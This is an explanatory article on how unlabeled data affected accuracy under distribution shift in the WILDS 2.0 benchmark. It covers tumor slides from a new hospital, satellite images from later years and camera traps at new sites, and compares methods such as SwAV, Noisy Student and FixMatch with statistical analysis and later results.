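Unlabeled data helped more on Camelyon17 than on any other WILDS 2.0 dataset. With SwAV, a tumor detector trained on labeled slides from three hospitals correctly classified 91.4% of the test patches from a fifth hospital, compared with 82.0% for the baseline, standard training with augmentation. Noisy Student also beat the baseline, with 86.7%, but the other four methods scored below it, three of them by more than 10 points.

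### The slides behind the patches

The labeled patches come from 50 slides, ten per hospital. The three training hospitals supply 302,436 training patches, the fourth 34,904, and the fifth, the test hospital, 85,054. A patch is 96 pixels wide and counts as tumor if the pathologists marked at least one pixel in its central 32-by-32 square.

Each hospital also has 90 slides without markings. Sagawa and colleagues drew 6,667 random patches from each of the fifth hospital's 90, 600,030 in total, and used only these as unlabeled data. The methods therefore had about two unlabeled patches from the new hospital for every labeled patch from the old hospitals.

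The labeled and unlabeled sets also differ in how many of their patches contain tumor. Half of the labeled patches do, because the benchmark's creators balanced the classes. The unlabeled patches are a random sample, and about 95% of the patches on a typical slide are normal, so Sagawa and colleagues expect a similar share of the unlabeled patches to be normal.

### The scores

The table gives accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation across replicates in parentheses. The last column gives the standard error of the out-of-distribution mean, first for ten replicates, then for three.

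| Method | Training hospitals | Fifth hospital | Difference from baseline | Standard error (10 / 3 replicates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no augmentation | 85.8 | 70.8 (7.2) | −11.2 | 2.3 / 4.2 |
| Standard training (baseline) | 90.6 | 82.0 (7.4) | – | 2.3 / 4.3 |
| CORAL | 90.4 | 77.9 (6.6) | −4.1 | 2.1 / 3.8 |
| DANN | 86.9 | 68.4 (9.2) | −13.6 | 2.9 / 5.3 |
| Pseudo-Label | 91.3 | 67.7 (8.2) | −14.3 | 2.6 / 4.7 |
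| FixMatch | 91.3 | 71.0 (4.9) | −11.0 | 1.5 / 2.8 |
| Noisy Student | 93.2 | 86.7 (1.7) | +4.7 | 0.5 / 1.0 |
| SwAV | 92.3 | 91.4 (2.0) | +9.4 | 0.6 / 1.2 |

Pseudo-Label and FixMatch did slightly better than the baseline at the training hospitals, so they learned the task. Although they had also trained on 600,030 patches from the fifth hospital, their accuracy was more than 20 points lower there, while SwAV's was less than one point lower.

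Nobody marked the tumors on the extra slides, so this dataset has no fully labeled run. Without one, there is no direct estimate of what perfect pseudo-labels would have achieved.

### What color augmentation contributes

Laboratories usually stain tissue with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the surrounding tissue pink. The strength of the dyes, the staining time and the scanner all affect the final shade, so the same kind of tissue can look pale at one hospital and dark at another.

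Color jitter, which randomly changes the colors of an image, imitates this variation. During training, the same tumor patch may appear pale one time and dark the next, always with the label "tumor". A rule such as "dark purple means tumor" then fails on many training patches, so training favors cues that recoloring doesn't change, such as the size and crowding of the nuclei. Sagawa and colleagues list 13 operations for strong augmentation, seven of which change color or brightness. A patch that gets two of the 13 at random has about a four in five chance of getting at least one of these seven.

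Augmentation raised the accuracy of standard training at the fifth hospital from 70.8% to 82.0% without any unlabeled data. It accounts for 11.2 of the 20.6 points by which SwAV beats standard training without augmentation, and SwAV's use of the unlabeled patches accounts for the other 9.4. Noisy Student's use of the patches added 4.7 points over standard training with augmentation.

These figures depend on how well the augmentation fits the shift. The operations in WILDS 2.0 are general-purpose, and some have no counterpart in a laboratory, such as inverting the brightest pixels. Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, used an augmentation designed for tissue slides, called stain color jitter, which varies the colors along the axes of the two dyes. They trained the same type of network as Sagawa and colleagues, with and without SwAV and with and without stain color jitter on the labeled patches.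 Their out-of-distribution accuracies, averaged over 20 runs, were:

| | No augmentation of labeled patches | Stain color jitter |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 65.2 | 90.5 |
| SwAV pretraining | 91.4 | 94.9 |

SwAV adds 26.2 points without stain color jitter but only 4.4 points with it. The two methods overlap, probably because SwAV also recolors its images and so trains the network to ignore differences in shade. A developer who knows that staining is the main problem can get most of the benefit from a suitable augmentation, without any slides from the new hospital. The unlabeled slides still help, because adding SwAV to stain color jitter cuts the error rate by almost half, from 9.5% to 5.1%.

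SwAV scored 91.4% in both papers, although Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned with strong augmentation and Qu and Xie used none. General-purpose augmentation may therefore add little after SwAV. However, Qu and Xie also trained the last layer by itself before training the whole network, which Sagawa and colleagues did not.

### Pretraining in general, or pretraining on the right hospital?

The Camelyon17 baseline starts from random weights instead of ImageNet weights, so SwAV's 9.4-point lead could come from learning general features of tissue as well as from learning what the fifth hospital's slides look like.

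Running SwAV on unlabeled patches from the three training hospitals could help tell these explanations apart. WILDS 2.0 includes 1,799,247 such patches, but the published experiments on this dataset used unlabeled data only from the target hospital. If accuracy at the fifth hospital still reached about 91%, the slides from that hospital would not have been necessary. SwAV improved accuracy by only 1.7 points at the training hospitals, so most of its benefit is in handling the shift. This doesn't settle the question, because general features of tissue could also be less sensitive to color.

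Noisy Student doesn't use self-supervised pretraining, so pretraining can't explain its 4.7-point gain. But its students train with dropout and more computation than the baseline, so the new hospital's patches may not account for all of the gain.

Pretraining of this kind doesn't always help, and on camera traps SwAV brought no improvement.

### How much single runs vary

The baseline's standard deviation is 7.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of runs fall between 74.6% and 89.4%. For SwAV, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the corresponding range is 89.4% to 93.4%. Noisy Student's standard deviation is 1.7 points.

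At the training hospitals, the baseline's standard deviation was only 1.2 points, so models that perform about equally well there can differ greatly at a new hospital. A likely reason is that several combinations of cues work about equally well on the training slides, but some work much better than others on the new hospital's slides, and chance determines which combination a run learns.

To compare the averages, we need the standard errors, which depend on whether there were three replicates, ten or some number in between. For independent runs, the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For SwAV and the baseline, this gives:

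√(2.3² + 0.6²) ≈ 2.4 with ten replicates, and √(4.3² + 1.2²) ≈ 4.4 with three

SwAV's lead of 9.4 points is about 3.9 times its standard error with ten replicates and 2.1 times with three. For Noisy Student, the ratios are 2.0 and 1.1, so the evidence for a higher average is much weaker. CORAL's deficit is at most 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The deficits of DANN, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch are all at least 3.6 times their standard errors with ten replicates and about twice with three.

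The 20 runs by Qu and Xie make it very unlikely that SwAV's benefit over unaugmented training is due to chance. Their 95% confidence intervals are 65.2 ± 1.1 without pretraining and 91.4 ± 0.9 with it. The first interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, a third of the 7.2 that Sagawa and colleagues found for unaugmented training. The average is also 5.6 points lower than theirs, so details of the training setup evidently affect both the average and the spread. All of these scores were measured on the same ten test slides.

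### Why self-training helped in one form and hurt in two

Of the three self-training methods, only Noisy Student beat the baseline. Sagawa and colleagues found FixMatch's result especially surprising because the method had done very well on DomainNet. They suggest that FixMatch and Pseudo-Label may perform worse because they update the pseudo-labels in every batch, whereas Noisy Student gets its labels from a fully trained teacher model.

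Early mistakes in the pseudo-labels could be more likely on this dataset for two reasons. The network starts from random weights, so its early predictions contain little information. There are also only two classes, so the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5. This makes a confidence threshold of 0.7, the lowest value in the search, easier to pass than it would be with dozens of classes. Sagawa and colleagues did not run an experiment that changed only the timing of the pseudo-labels, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

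### Could the different tumor shares explain the failures?

Another possible cause is label-proportion shift, since about half of the labeled patches contain tumor but only about 5% of the unlabeled ones do. Sagawa and colleagues describe this difference but did not test whether it affected the results. This hypothesis applies most directly to DANN and CORAL.

As in the earlier example with animal photos, perfectly matched features would make the head predict "tumor" for the same share p of patches in both sets. A classifier's error rate is at least the difference between the share it predicts and the true share, so:

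error on labeled patches ≥ |0.50 − p|

error on unlabeled patches ≥ |p − 0.05|

The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 45 percentage points, whatever the value of p. If the model predicts tumor for half of the patches, it can be perfect on the labeled set but must be wrong on at least 45% of the unlabeled set. If it predicts tumor for 5%, the reverse is true. If it predicts tumor for 27.5%, it must be wrong on at least 22.5% of each set.

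If a model makes no mistakes on the labeled patches but predicts tumor for half of the unlabeled ones, it can at best find all the real tumors, which are 5% of the unlabeled patches. Its other tumor predictions, covering 45% of the unlabeled patches, are false alarms. Since 95% of the unlabeled patches are normal, the model misclassifies 45/95, or 47%, of the normal ones. Half of the test patches are normal, and if the test patches of each class resemble the unlabeled ones, the model misclassifies 47% of that half too. Its reported test accuracy can then be no higher than about 76%.

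The limit on test accuracy is slightly higher for a model that makes some mistakes on the labeled patches, because it can predict tumor less often. CORAL was wrong on 9.6% of the held-out patches from the training hospitals and DANN on 13.1%. With perfectly matched features, these error rates would limit test accuracy to about 81% and 83%. The actual scores, 77.9% and 68.4%, are below these limits. This is compatible with the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, because the penalties only push the features toward a match, and CORAL compares only means and covariances. If the hypothesis is right, the models should also raise many false alarms and miss few tumors, but the published accuracies don't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

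Self-training would be affected differently, because nothing forces the predicted shares to be equal and correct pseudo-labels would be about 95% "normal". Noisy Student weights the labeled and unlabeled losses equally, so the effective share of tumor patches in training would fall from 50% to 27.5%. This could make the model predict tumor too rarely on a balanced test set. But Noisy Student trained on the same unlabeled patches and still improved, so label-proportion shift can't by itself explain why FixMatch and Pseudo-Label did worse.

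### What RLSbench found

In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested how sensitive such methods are to label-proportion shift. They built 56 pairs of source and target data from 14 datasets, including Camelyon17. They then resampled each target to vary how common the classes were, using five levels of shift, from none to severe, and two random draws per level. This gave 560 test cases, on which they compared 13 methods, training more than 30,000 models.

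A parameter α controls the severity, and smaller values allow larger changes. If a target is originally half tumor, its new tumor share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points at α = 10, 25 at α = 3, 35 at α = 1 and 41 at α = 0.5, the most severe level. The 45-point difference in WILDS 2.0 is therefore comparable to the most severe changes in RLSbench.

When the class proportions changed little or not at all, the methods often beat training on source data alone. When the proportions changed most severely, the methods were often less accurate on the image datasets than source-only training. Noisy Student was the exception, which fits its success on Camelyon17 in WILDS 2.0.

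Garg and colleagues also tested two corrections:

- Resampling balances the classes in both datasets before each pass through the data. For the target, it uses the model's current predictions in place of the unknown labels.
- Reweighting estimates the target's class proportions after training, then adjusts the model's predicted probabilities to match them.

Together, the corrections often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts in class proportions, and changed it by less than half a point when there was no such shift. Reweighting would not suit the WILDS 2.0 test, because it would adjust the model to a hospital where 5% of patches contain tumor, while half of the test patches do. This problem doesn't arise in RLSbench, where the test data have the same altered proportions as the unlabeled data.

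The Camelyon17 results in RLSbench are almost the reverse of those in WILDS 2.0:

| Method | RLSbench | RLSbench with resampling | WILDS 2.0, fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training with augmentation | 77.0 | – | 82.0 |
| DANN | 86.7 | 88.4 | 68.4 |
| FixMatch | 86.3 | 86.6 | 71.0 |
| Noisy Student | 79.3 | 79.2 | 86.7 |

The RLSbench figures are averages over the five levels and over three targets: held-out patches from the training hospitals, patches from the fourth hospital and patches from the fifth. They can't be compared directly with the WILDS 2.0 scores, but how each method compares with standard training is still informative. Although both benchmarks used the same type of network without ImageNet weights, DANN and FixMatch gained more than 9 points over standard training in RLSbench and lost 11 or more in WILDS 2.0.

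Label-proportion shift could account for part of this reversal. Garg and colleagues took their unlabeled patches from the benchmark's labeled data and hid the labels, so half of the patches contained tumor before the resampling, and at most levels the imbalance was smaller than in WILDS 2.0. But if this were the main cause, balancing the classes would probably have helped a lot, and it improved DANN by only 1.7 points and FixMatch by 0.3 on average. These averages include the milder levels, where there was little imbalance to correct, so the effect may be larger at the severe levels.

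#### Other differences between the two tests

RLSbench made adaptation easier than WILDS 2.0 did in at least one respect. Garg and colleagues randomly split each target's patches into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the unlabeled and test patches can come from the same slides, which never happens in WILDS 2.0. A method that adapts to the colors of particular slides would therefore have an advantage only in RLSbench.

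DANN's learning rates also differed. In WILDS 2.0, the featurizer's learning rate was a tenth of the head's on every dataset. A low rate is common for a pretrained featurizer, which needs only small changes, but on Camelyon17 the featurizer starts from random weights. Garg and colleagues used the lower rate only for pretrained networks and the full rate otherwise. The featurizer's low rate could help explain why DANN had the lowest accuracy of the seven augmented runs even at the training hospitals.

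Batch normalization may matter too. In WILDS 2.0, the four methods that fell below the baseline are the ones that normalize labeled and unlabeled patches together, while Noisy Student and SwAV normalize them separately. Garg and colleagues tested a method called BN-adapt, which only recomputes a trained model's normalization statistics on the target images. This raised the average on Camelyon17 from 77.0% to 85.7%, so normalization has a large effect on these slides, but it may not explain the failures. DANN and FixMatch did well in the tests by Garg and colleagues, who based their code for both methods on that of WILDS 2.0 and may have kept its joint normalization.

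RLSbench also did not reproduce the 11.2-point gain from augmentation reported in WILDS 2.0. Standard training averaged 77.4% on Camelyon17 without augmentation and 77.0% with it. One possible reason is that RLSbench chose settings by accuracy on held-out source data, while WILDS 2.0 used accuracy on the fourth hospital. Settings chosen on another hospital's slides are more likely to favor models that stay accurate when the colors change.

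A more direct test of label-proportion shift would change only the unlabeled patches in the WILDS 2.0 setup. One could use the baseline's predictions to select equal numbers of likely tumor and likely normal patches, then train DANN and FixMatch on them. If their accuracy rose well above 70%, the imbalance would be a probable cause.

### Higher scores since 2021

Later methods have raised the best accuracy at the fifth hospital to about 95%. Qu and Xie reached 94.9% with SwAV and stain color jitter, slightly more than the 93.8% they report for ICON, a later method that also uses unlabeled data. Accuracy at the training hospitals rose to 98.5%, which shows that the task allows higher accuracy there than the 92.3% SwAV achieved in WILDS 2.0. A self-supervised vision transformer ranks first, with 95.44%, in Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, an online list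 of published scores. Its entry is dated July 2024.

Another approach is to pretrain on slides from many more hospitals. Sagawa and colleagues pointed to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection with tens of thousands of slides, and noted that the slides need not show breast cancer. Pathology foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad collections of slides, follow this approach. Their results would not show how much a hospital's own unlabeled slides contribute, because the models also differ from the WILDS 2.0 baseline in size and amount of pretraining.

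Small differences among the top scores mean little. Wizwand lists 92.1% for standard training with targeted augmentation, while Qu and Xie obtained 90.5% with their version of that approach. This difference is larger than the one between Qu and Xie's best result and ICON's.

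## Satellite images from later years: a smaller gain

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) is the other dataset on which Sagawa and colleagues found a clear gain from unlabeled data. The task is to assign a satellite image to one of 62 types of building or land use. As with the tumor slides, Noisy Student and SwAV beat standard training and the other four methods fell below it. But the gains were only 3.0 and 1.5 percentage points, while true labels for the same extra images added 23.9.

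### Old and new images of the same places

The labeled training images date from 2002 to 2013, and the test images from 2016 to 2018. Labeling such images takes map data and human annotators. A model that could adapt to later years by learning from unlabeled images would need new labels less often.

The official score is the model's lowest accuracy across five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. Images in a leftover "Other" group don't count toward it, according to *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), which proposes another method for distribution shifts. Standard training with augmentation scores 60.6% on held-out images from the training years and 34.8% on the later images.

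The dataset has 76,863 labeled training images and 173,208 unlabeled target images. Some of the unlabeled images show places absent from the labeled data, and others show places from the training set at a later date. None show a place in the test set, so a method can't raise its score by learning to recognize the test sites.

Sagawa and colleagues don't say how many images each group contains, but their counts allow a rough estimate. The 11,948 unlabeled images from 2002 to 2013 all come from new places. The labeled test data has about twice as many images from 2016 to 2018 (22,108) as from the training years (11,327). If the ratio is the same for unlabeled images from new places, about 23,000 of the unlabeled target images come from those places. The other 150,000, or 87%, would then come from places in the training set. In that case, the unlabeled target images mostly show how familiar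 places look in later years.

### The scores and their uncertainty

The table gives worst-region accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation across replicates in parentheses. The last column shows each difference from the baseline divided by its standard error, first for ten replicates and then for three.

| Method | Training years | 2016–2018 | Difference from baseline | Difference ÷ standard error (10 / 3 replicates) |
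|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no augmentation | 59.3 | 33.7 (1.5) | −1.1 | 1.6 / 0.9 |
| Standard training (baseline) | 60.6 | 34.8 (1.5) | – | – |
| CORAL | 58.9 | 34.1 (0.6) | −0.7 | 1.4 / 0.8 |
| DANN | 57.9 | 34.6 (1.7) | −0.2 | 0.3 / 0.2 |
| Pseudo-Label | 60.9 | 33.7 (0.2) | −1.1 | 2.3 / 1.3 |
| FixMatch | 58.6 | 32.1 (2.0) | −2.7 | 3.4 / 1.9 |
| Noisy Student | 61.3 | 37.8 (0.6) | +3.0 | 5.9 / 3.2 |
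| SwAV | 61.8 | 36.3 (1.0) | +1.5 | 2.6 / 1.4 |
| Fully labeled run | 65.4 | 58.7 (1.4) | +23.9 | 37 / 20 |

Chance alone rarely produces a ratio much above 2, but the threshold should be higher with three replicates because they give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Noisy Student's gain is convincing with ten replicates and likely to be real even with three. SwAV's gain is probably real with ten replicates but could easily be chance with three. The evidence for FixMatch's loss falls between those two. CORAL and DANN are indistinguishable from the baseline with either number of replicates.

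Noisy Student and SwAV also differ in where they help. Noisy Student gained 0.7 points on the training years and 3.0 on the later ones, so most of its benefit comes from handling the shift. SwAV gained 1.2 and 1.5 points, which may mean it learned better features for satellite images in general.

Augmentation alone added 1.1 points, a tenth of what it added on the tumor slides. Random changes to color and shape apparently reproduce little of the difference between the earlier and later images.

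### How much of the headroom the methods recovered

The fully labeled run shows how much the baseline could have gained from the same images with their true labels. Noisy Student recovered this share of the gain:

(37.8 − 34.8) / (58.7 − 34.8) = 3.0 / 23.9 ≈ 13%

SwAV closes about 6% of the headroom. Raising or lowering Noisy Student's lead by one standard error, computed from three replicates, changes its share to 16% or 9%, so most of the headroom remains either way.

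The fully labeled score is only an informal ceiling, partly because the images alone may not be enough to determine every label. The fully labeled run also used 250,071 labeled images, more than three times as many as the baseline. More labels help even without a shift, and here they raised the score on the training years by 4.8 points. The ceiling also comes from a single network, DenseNet-121 with ImageNet weights, and a stronger network could exceed it.

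Some of the missing labels may be recoverable from older images of the same places. If an unlabeled image from 2017 shows a place that also has a labeled image from 2010, the old label is still correct unless the land use has changed. The data include each image's location, so a program could copy such labels. None of the six methods tested on FMoW did this, because Sagawa and colleagues used the location only to divide the data into domains.

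### Why Noisy Student helped and FixMatch hurt

Noisy Student scored 5.7 points higher than FixMatch. Sagawa and colleagues attribute the gap to the timing of the pseudo-labels, as they do for the tumor slides. FixMatch recomputes the pseudo-labels in every batch from the start of training, while Noisy Student gets them from a fully trained teacher and keeps them fixed.

Suppose a model confidently mistakes some hospitals in the 2017 images for schools. FixMatch trains the model on these wrong labels, then uses the updated model to label the next batch. The model is now more likely to mistake other hospitals for schools, and more of these mistakes pass the confidence threshold. Noisy Student's teacher may make the same mistakes at first, but their number can't grow while the student trains.

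*Barely-Supervised Learning* (2021) calls this growth of errors "error drift" and describes a trade-off between it and a shortage of pseudo-labels. In an experiment with only 40 labeled images, a high confidence threshold left FixMatch with too few pseudo-labels. A lower threshold produced more, but many were wrong, and the problem became worse later in training. FMoW has thousands of labeled images, so a shortage is less likely there than drift. The drift may also occur at a different time than on the tumor slides, because with 62 classes, an untrained head's predictions rarely pass the confidence threshold, and few of its first guesses become pseudo-labels. If drift caused the loss on FMoW, it probably began with confident mistakes later in training.

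#### Evidence from other datasets

Recomputing pseudo-labels in every batch is not always harmful. FixMatch does this on every dataset, and it did very well on DomainNet's sketches. Garg and colleagues compared methods under changing class proportions on image datasets that included three periods of FMoW. With their two corrections for class proportions, FixMatch had the best overall result on the image datasets while still recomputing its pseudo-labels in every batch.

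A difference in class proportions between the labeled and unlabeled images is a less plausible explanation for FixMatch's failure on FMoW than for the tumor slides, though this result might suggest it. Garg and colleagues describe the natural differences in class proportions as minor or absent in the datasets they used. If most of the unlabeled FMoW images come from training places, that would also tend to keep the proportions similar. However, proportions that match worldwide could still differ within the worst region.

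Apart from timing, FixMatch and Noisy Student also differ in their confidence threshold, batch normalization and dropout. Only Noisy Student used dropout, which plausibly contributes to the gap between them, because Xie and colleagues found that noise in the student's training is important for helping it outperform its teacher. They also found that adding noise to the teacher lowers accuracy. This can't explain the gap between FixMatch and Noisy Student, because both label lightly changed images, but it may have hurt Pseudo-Label, which labels heavily changed ones.

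#### A test of update speed alone

*Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026) varied the timing separately, though for a different task. It adapts an object detector to a new domain without using the original labeled data. A teacher supplies the pseudo-labels, and each update of the teacher keeps 99.9% of its old weights and takes 0.1% from the student. Under one domain shift, the detector had these scores, measured by mean average precision, for which higher is better:

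| When the teacher changes | Score |
|---|---|
| Once per pass through the data | 47.4 |
| Never | 46.2 |
| Twice per pass | 45.8 |

Updating the teacher in every batch also gave a lower score than updating it once per pass, which supports the idea that very frequent updates can hurt. But a teacher that never changed did worse than one that changed once per pass, so slower isn't always better. The best schedule resembles Noisy Student's in that the labels stay fixed for a while and then improve. Still, the scores in the table differ by at most 1.6 points, and this teacher changes much more gradually than FixMatch's labels do. The experiment makes Sagawa and colleagues' explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show that timing accounts for the 5.7-point gap on FMoW.

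A direct test would be to run FixMatch on FMoW with pseudo-labels from the finished baseline model and refresh them only after training had converged. The threshold and normalization would stay the same, and there would still be no dropout. If accuracy rose above 34.8%, the constant updates to the pseudo-labels would be the likely cause of the original drop in accuracy.

### Gains from stronger models and from coordinates

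Later work has raised worst-region accuracy much further without any unlabeled target images. Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, started from CLIP ViT-L/14, a network with 428 million weights already trained on pairs of images and texts from the internet. After standard training on the labeled FMoW images, it reached 47.6%. This is a gain of 12.8 points over the WILDS 2.0 baseline, more than four times Noisy Student's gain.

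Sagawa and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing forms of broad pretraining appeared insufficient for WILDS, since many of their models started from ImageNet or BERT-type weights and still did poorly under the shifts. On FMoW, starting from CLIP evidently helps a great deal. It's harder to say why, because CLIP differs from the baseline in architecture and size as well as in pretraining data. The web images it was trained on may also include satellite pictures from the later years.

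Crasto and Rolf then added the coordinates of each image, which satellite data usually include. Their best version for FMoW has four components:

1. An image encoder, CLIP, turns the picture into features.
2. A location encoder, which draws on earlier training with geotagged photos, turns latitude and longitude into a second set of features.
3. Each world region has its own prediction head, and the location features determine how much weight each head's prediction gets.
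4. During training, an additional loss rewards location features from which a small classifier can tell the region.

The model can therefore use several heads for one image, for example if the image comes from a place that resembles parts of two regions. This version reached 55.8%, 8.2 points more than CLIP with standard training. When Crasto and Rolf replaced the coordinates with region labels, accuracy was 51.7%, so about half of the gain depended on knowing the location more precisely. The average over all images hardly changed, at 66.6% compared with 67.1%. The best score on the public WILDS leaderboard for FMoW was 51.8% in November 2025.

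The following table separates these gains from those of unlabeled data. All the scores are worst-region accuracies on the official test images.

| Change | Unlabeled target images | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add Noisy Student to DenseNet-121 | yes | 34.8 | 37.8 | 3.0 |
| Add SwAV to DenseNet-121 | yes | 34.8 | 36.3 | 1.5 |
| Replace DenseNet-121 with CLIP | no | 34.8 | 47.6 | 12.8 |
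| Add coordinates and region heads to CLIP | no | 47.6 | 55.8 | 8.2 |

The CLIP scores come close to the fully labeled run's 58.7%, but that run used the weaker network. CLIP trained with true labels for the later images might score much higher, so there may still be much room for improvement.

### Continued pretraining on satellite images

A strong starting model might still benefit from further training on unlabeled satellite images. Khanna, Irgau and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ExPLoRA* with DINOv2, a large vision network that learned from everyday photos without labels. ExPLoRA continues the same kind of training on satellite images, but fully retrains only one or two of the network's blocks and makes small adjustments to the rest. The network then learns the 62 classes from labeled images.

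Continued pretraining raised accuracy from 78.1% to 79.3% when Khanna and colleagues then trained the whole network on the labels. When they froze the network and trained only a final layer, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 77.5%. The unlabeled images improved the features considerably, but training the whole network on labels could achieve most of the same improvement. The 1.2-point gain is the better comparison for SwAV in WILDS 2.0, where the labeled stage also trains the whole network. That gain also depends on the starting model. Continued pretraining added only 0.3 points with MAE, a network first trained to reconstruct missing parts of photos.

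These experiments isolate the contribution of unlabeled images, since the starting model stays the same, but they don't measure how well that contribution carries over to later years. They report average accuracy on the ordinary FMoW validation set, not worst-region accuracy on the WILDS test years, so the 79.3% is not comparable with Noisy Student's 37.8%. Khanna and colleagues did test ExPLoRA on WILDS data, but only on tumors, camera traps and wheat.

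Pretraining on satellite images also doesn't guarantee robustness to other problems. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) compared networks pretrained on satellite images with networks pretrained on web images when some of the training labels were wrong. After fine-tuning at the same learning rate, the robustness of the two kinds was within 3 points on eight of nine datasets. Wrong labels are a different problem from later years, but the result is a reason to test a model pretrained on satellite images on later images before assuming it will work well on them.

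## Animal species at new camera traps: no gain

On iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset, Sagawa and colleagues found that none of the six methods they tried beat standard training. The best, Noisy Student, scored 32.1, compared with 32.2 for standard training with augmentation. The unlabeled photos did contain useful information, because standard training reached 44.0 when given the true labels for most of them.

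### The cameras and their photos

A camera trap stays in one place, so all its photos have nearly the same background. A model can learn to connect a particular fallen tree with the wild pigs that often walk past it. At another camera there is no such tree, the light is different and other species are common. The animals are also often blurred, far away or half hidden, which makes them hard to identify without using the background.

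The photos come from the Wildlife Conservation Society, which has cameras in many countries. A model assigns each photo to one of 182 classes, including "empty" for photos without an animal. The cameras fall into four groups that don't overlap:

| Cameras | Number of cameras | Photos | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 | Used for training |
| Validation | 32 | 14,961 | Used to choose settings |
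| Test | 48 | 42,791 | Used for the final score |
| Extra | 3,215 | 819,120 | Hidden from the methods |

The in-distribution score comes from another 8,154 photos taken by the training cameras.

WILDS 2.0 has no unlabeled photos from the 48 test cameras, so the methods had to learn from the extra cameras. A conservation group would be in the same position if it had a large archive and wanted a model for cameras it had not yet installed. One such archive, the online collection Wildlife Insights, held almost 20 million camera-trap images, many of them unlabeled, when Sagawa and colleagues wrote their paper.

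### The scores

The official metric, macro F1, gives every species equal weight. The F1 score of one species combines precision (how many of the model's sightings are correct) and recall (how many of the real ones it finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set has 900 empty photos, 90 of antelopes and 10 of leopards. A model that labels every leopard an antelope and everything else correctly has an accuracy of 99%. Its F1 scores are 1 for "empty", 0.95 for antelopes and 0 for leopards, so its macro F1 is only 0.65. A model with a low macro F1 on iWildCam can therefore still have a much higher accuracy on common species.

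The table gives macro F1 in percent, with the standard deviation across replicates in parentheses. Qu and Xie restate some of these scores with 95% confidence intervals whose width implies three replicates, so the last column assumes three.

| Method | Training cameras | Test cameras | Difference from baseline | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no augmentation | 46.7 | 30.6 (1.1) | −1.6 | 1.7 |
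| Standard training (baseline) | 47.0 | 32.2 (1.2) | – | – |
| CORAL | 40.5 | 27.9 (0.4) | −4.3 | 5.9 |
| DANN | 48.5 | 31.9 (1.4) | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pseudo-Label | 47.3 | 30.3 (0.4) | −1.9 | 2.6 |
| FixMatch | 46.3 | 31.0 (1.3) | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| Noisy Student | 47.5 | 32.1 (0.7) | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| SwAV | 47.3 | 29.0 (2.0) | −3.2 | 2.4 |
| Fully labeled run | 54.6 | 44.0 (2.3) | +11.8 | 7.9 |

Only CORAL did clearly worse than the baseline. It also lost 6.5 points at the training cameras, so its penalty made the species harder to learn in general. Pseudo-Label and SwAV probably did worse than the baseline too, but three replicates are too few to be sure. The other three methods are indistinguishable from the baseline.

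The experiment could have missed a small gain. On the satellite images of FMoW, Noisy Student recovered about 13% of what true labels would have added. The same share here would be a gain of 1.5 points. The standard error of Noisy Student's difference from the baseline is 0.8 points, so a real gain of 1.5 points is barely compatible with the measured −0.1. The result rules out a large benefit from Noisy Student, but it doesn't show that the method works worse on camera traps than on satellite images. ICON, a later method that uses unlabeled data, reached 34.5 according to Qu and Xie.

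### No photos from the test cameras

Sagawa and colleagues point out that the two datasets with clear gains had unlabeled data from the target domain, which iWildCam lacked. A method can't adjust to a new camera's background without photos from that camera.

But the fully labeled run had no photos from the test cameras either, and it gained 11.8 points. Photos from other cameras can evidently improve a model's performance on new ones a lot, at least when the labels are correct. They show the same species from more angles and against more backgrounds, which should make the model rely less on any single background.

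The methods may still have performed worse because they had no unlabeled photos from the test cameras. CORAL and DANN, for instance, made the features of photos from the training cameras more like those of photos from the extra cameras, which helps at the test cameras only if these resemble the extra ones. One could measure this effect by dividing the photos from each test camera by date, giving the methods the earlier ones without labels and testing on the later ones.

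### How much the cameras differ

Sagawa and colleagues' second explanation is that the labeled and unlabeled photos differ more from each other than those used to develop FixMatch and Noisy Student. FixMatch took both kinds from the same collection. Noisy Student used two collections, but both consisted of everyday photos.

The appendix of the same paper describes the labeled and unlabeled camera traps as very similar in distribution. The only exception it mentions is that the labeled set has no cameras with photos from before the Landsat 8 satellite, launched in 2013, began to supply data. The two sets can be similar overall even though they share no camera backgrounds, as would happen if a large pool of cameras were divided at random.

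A difference between the labeled and unlabeled images can't be the whole explanation, because some of the same methods worked despite such differences on other datasets. Noisy Student improved results on tumor slides from another hospital, and FixMatch did very well when the labeled images were photos and the unlabeled ones were sketches.

### Species that the model has no name for

Of the 819,120 unlabeled photos, 108,452 (13%) show species that do not occur in the labeled training or test data. The model can only predict one of its 182 classes, so every pseudo-label for these photos is wrong.

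This affects Noisy Student most directly, because it keeps all its pseudo-labels. It gives equal weight to the average loss on labeled photos and the average loss on unlabeled ones, so about 6.6% of the total weight goes to photos whose pseudo-labels can't be right. FixMatch and Pseudo-Label discard photos on which the model's confidence is low, which should remove some of the unknown species. But the model's confidence may still be high for an unknown antelope that closely resembles a known one.

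The test photos show none of these species, so mislabeling them does not directly reduce the model's test accuracy. The harm would be indirect. If thousands of photos of an unknown antelope are labeled as a known one, the model learns a less precise representation of the known species.

It is unclear how much this matters, because Sagawa and colleagues did not report a run of Noisy Student without the 108,452 photos. They left these photos out of the fully labeled run but kept them for the other methods. Running Noisy Student without them would be simple, since the true labels exist. Wrong pseudo-labels can't explain SwAV's low score, because SwAV doesn't predict species during pretraining.

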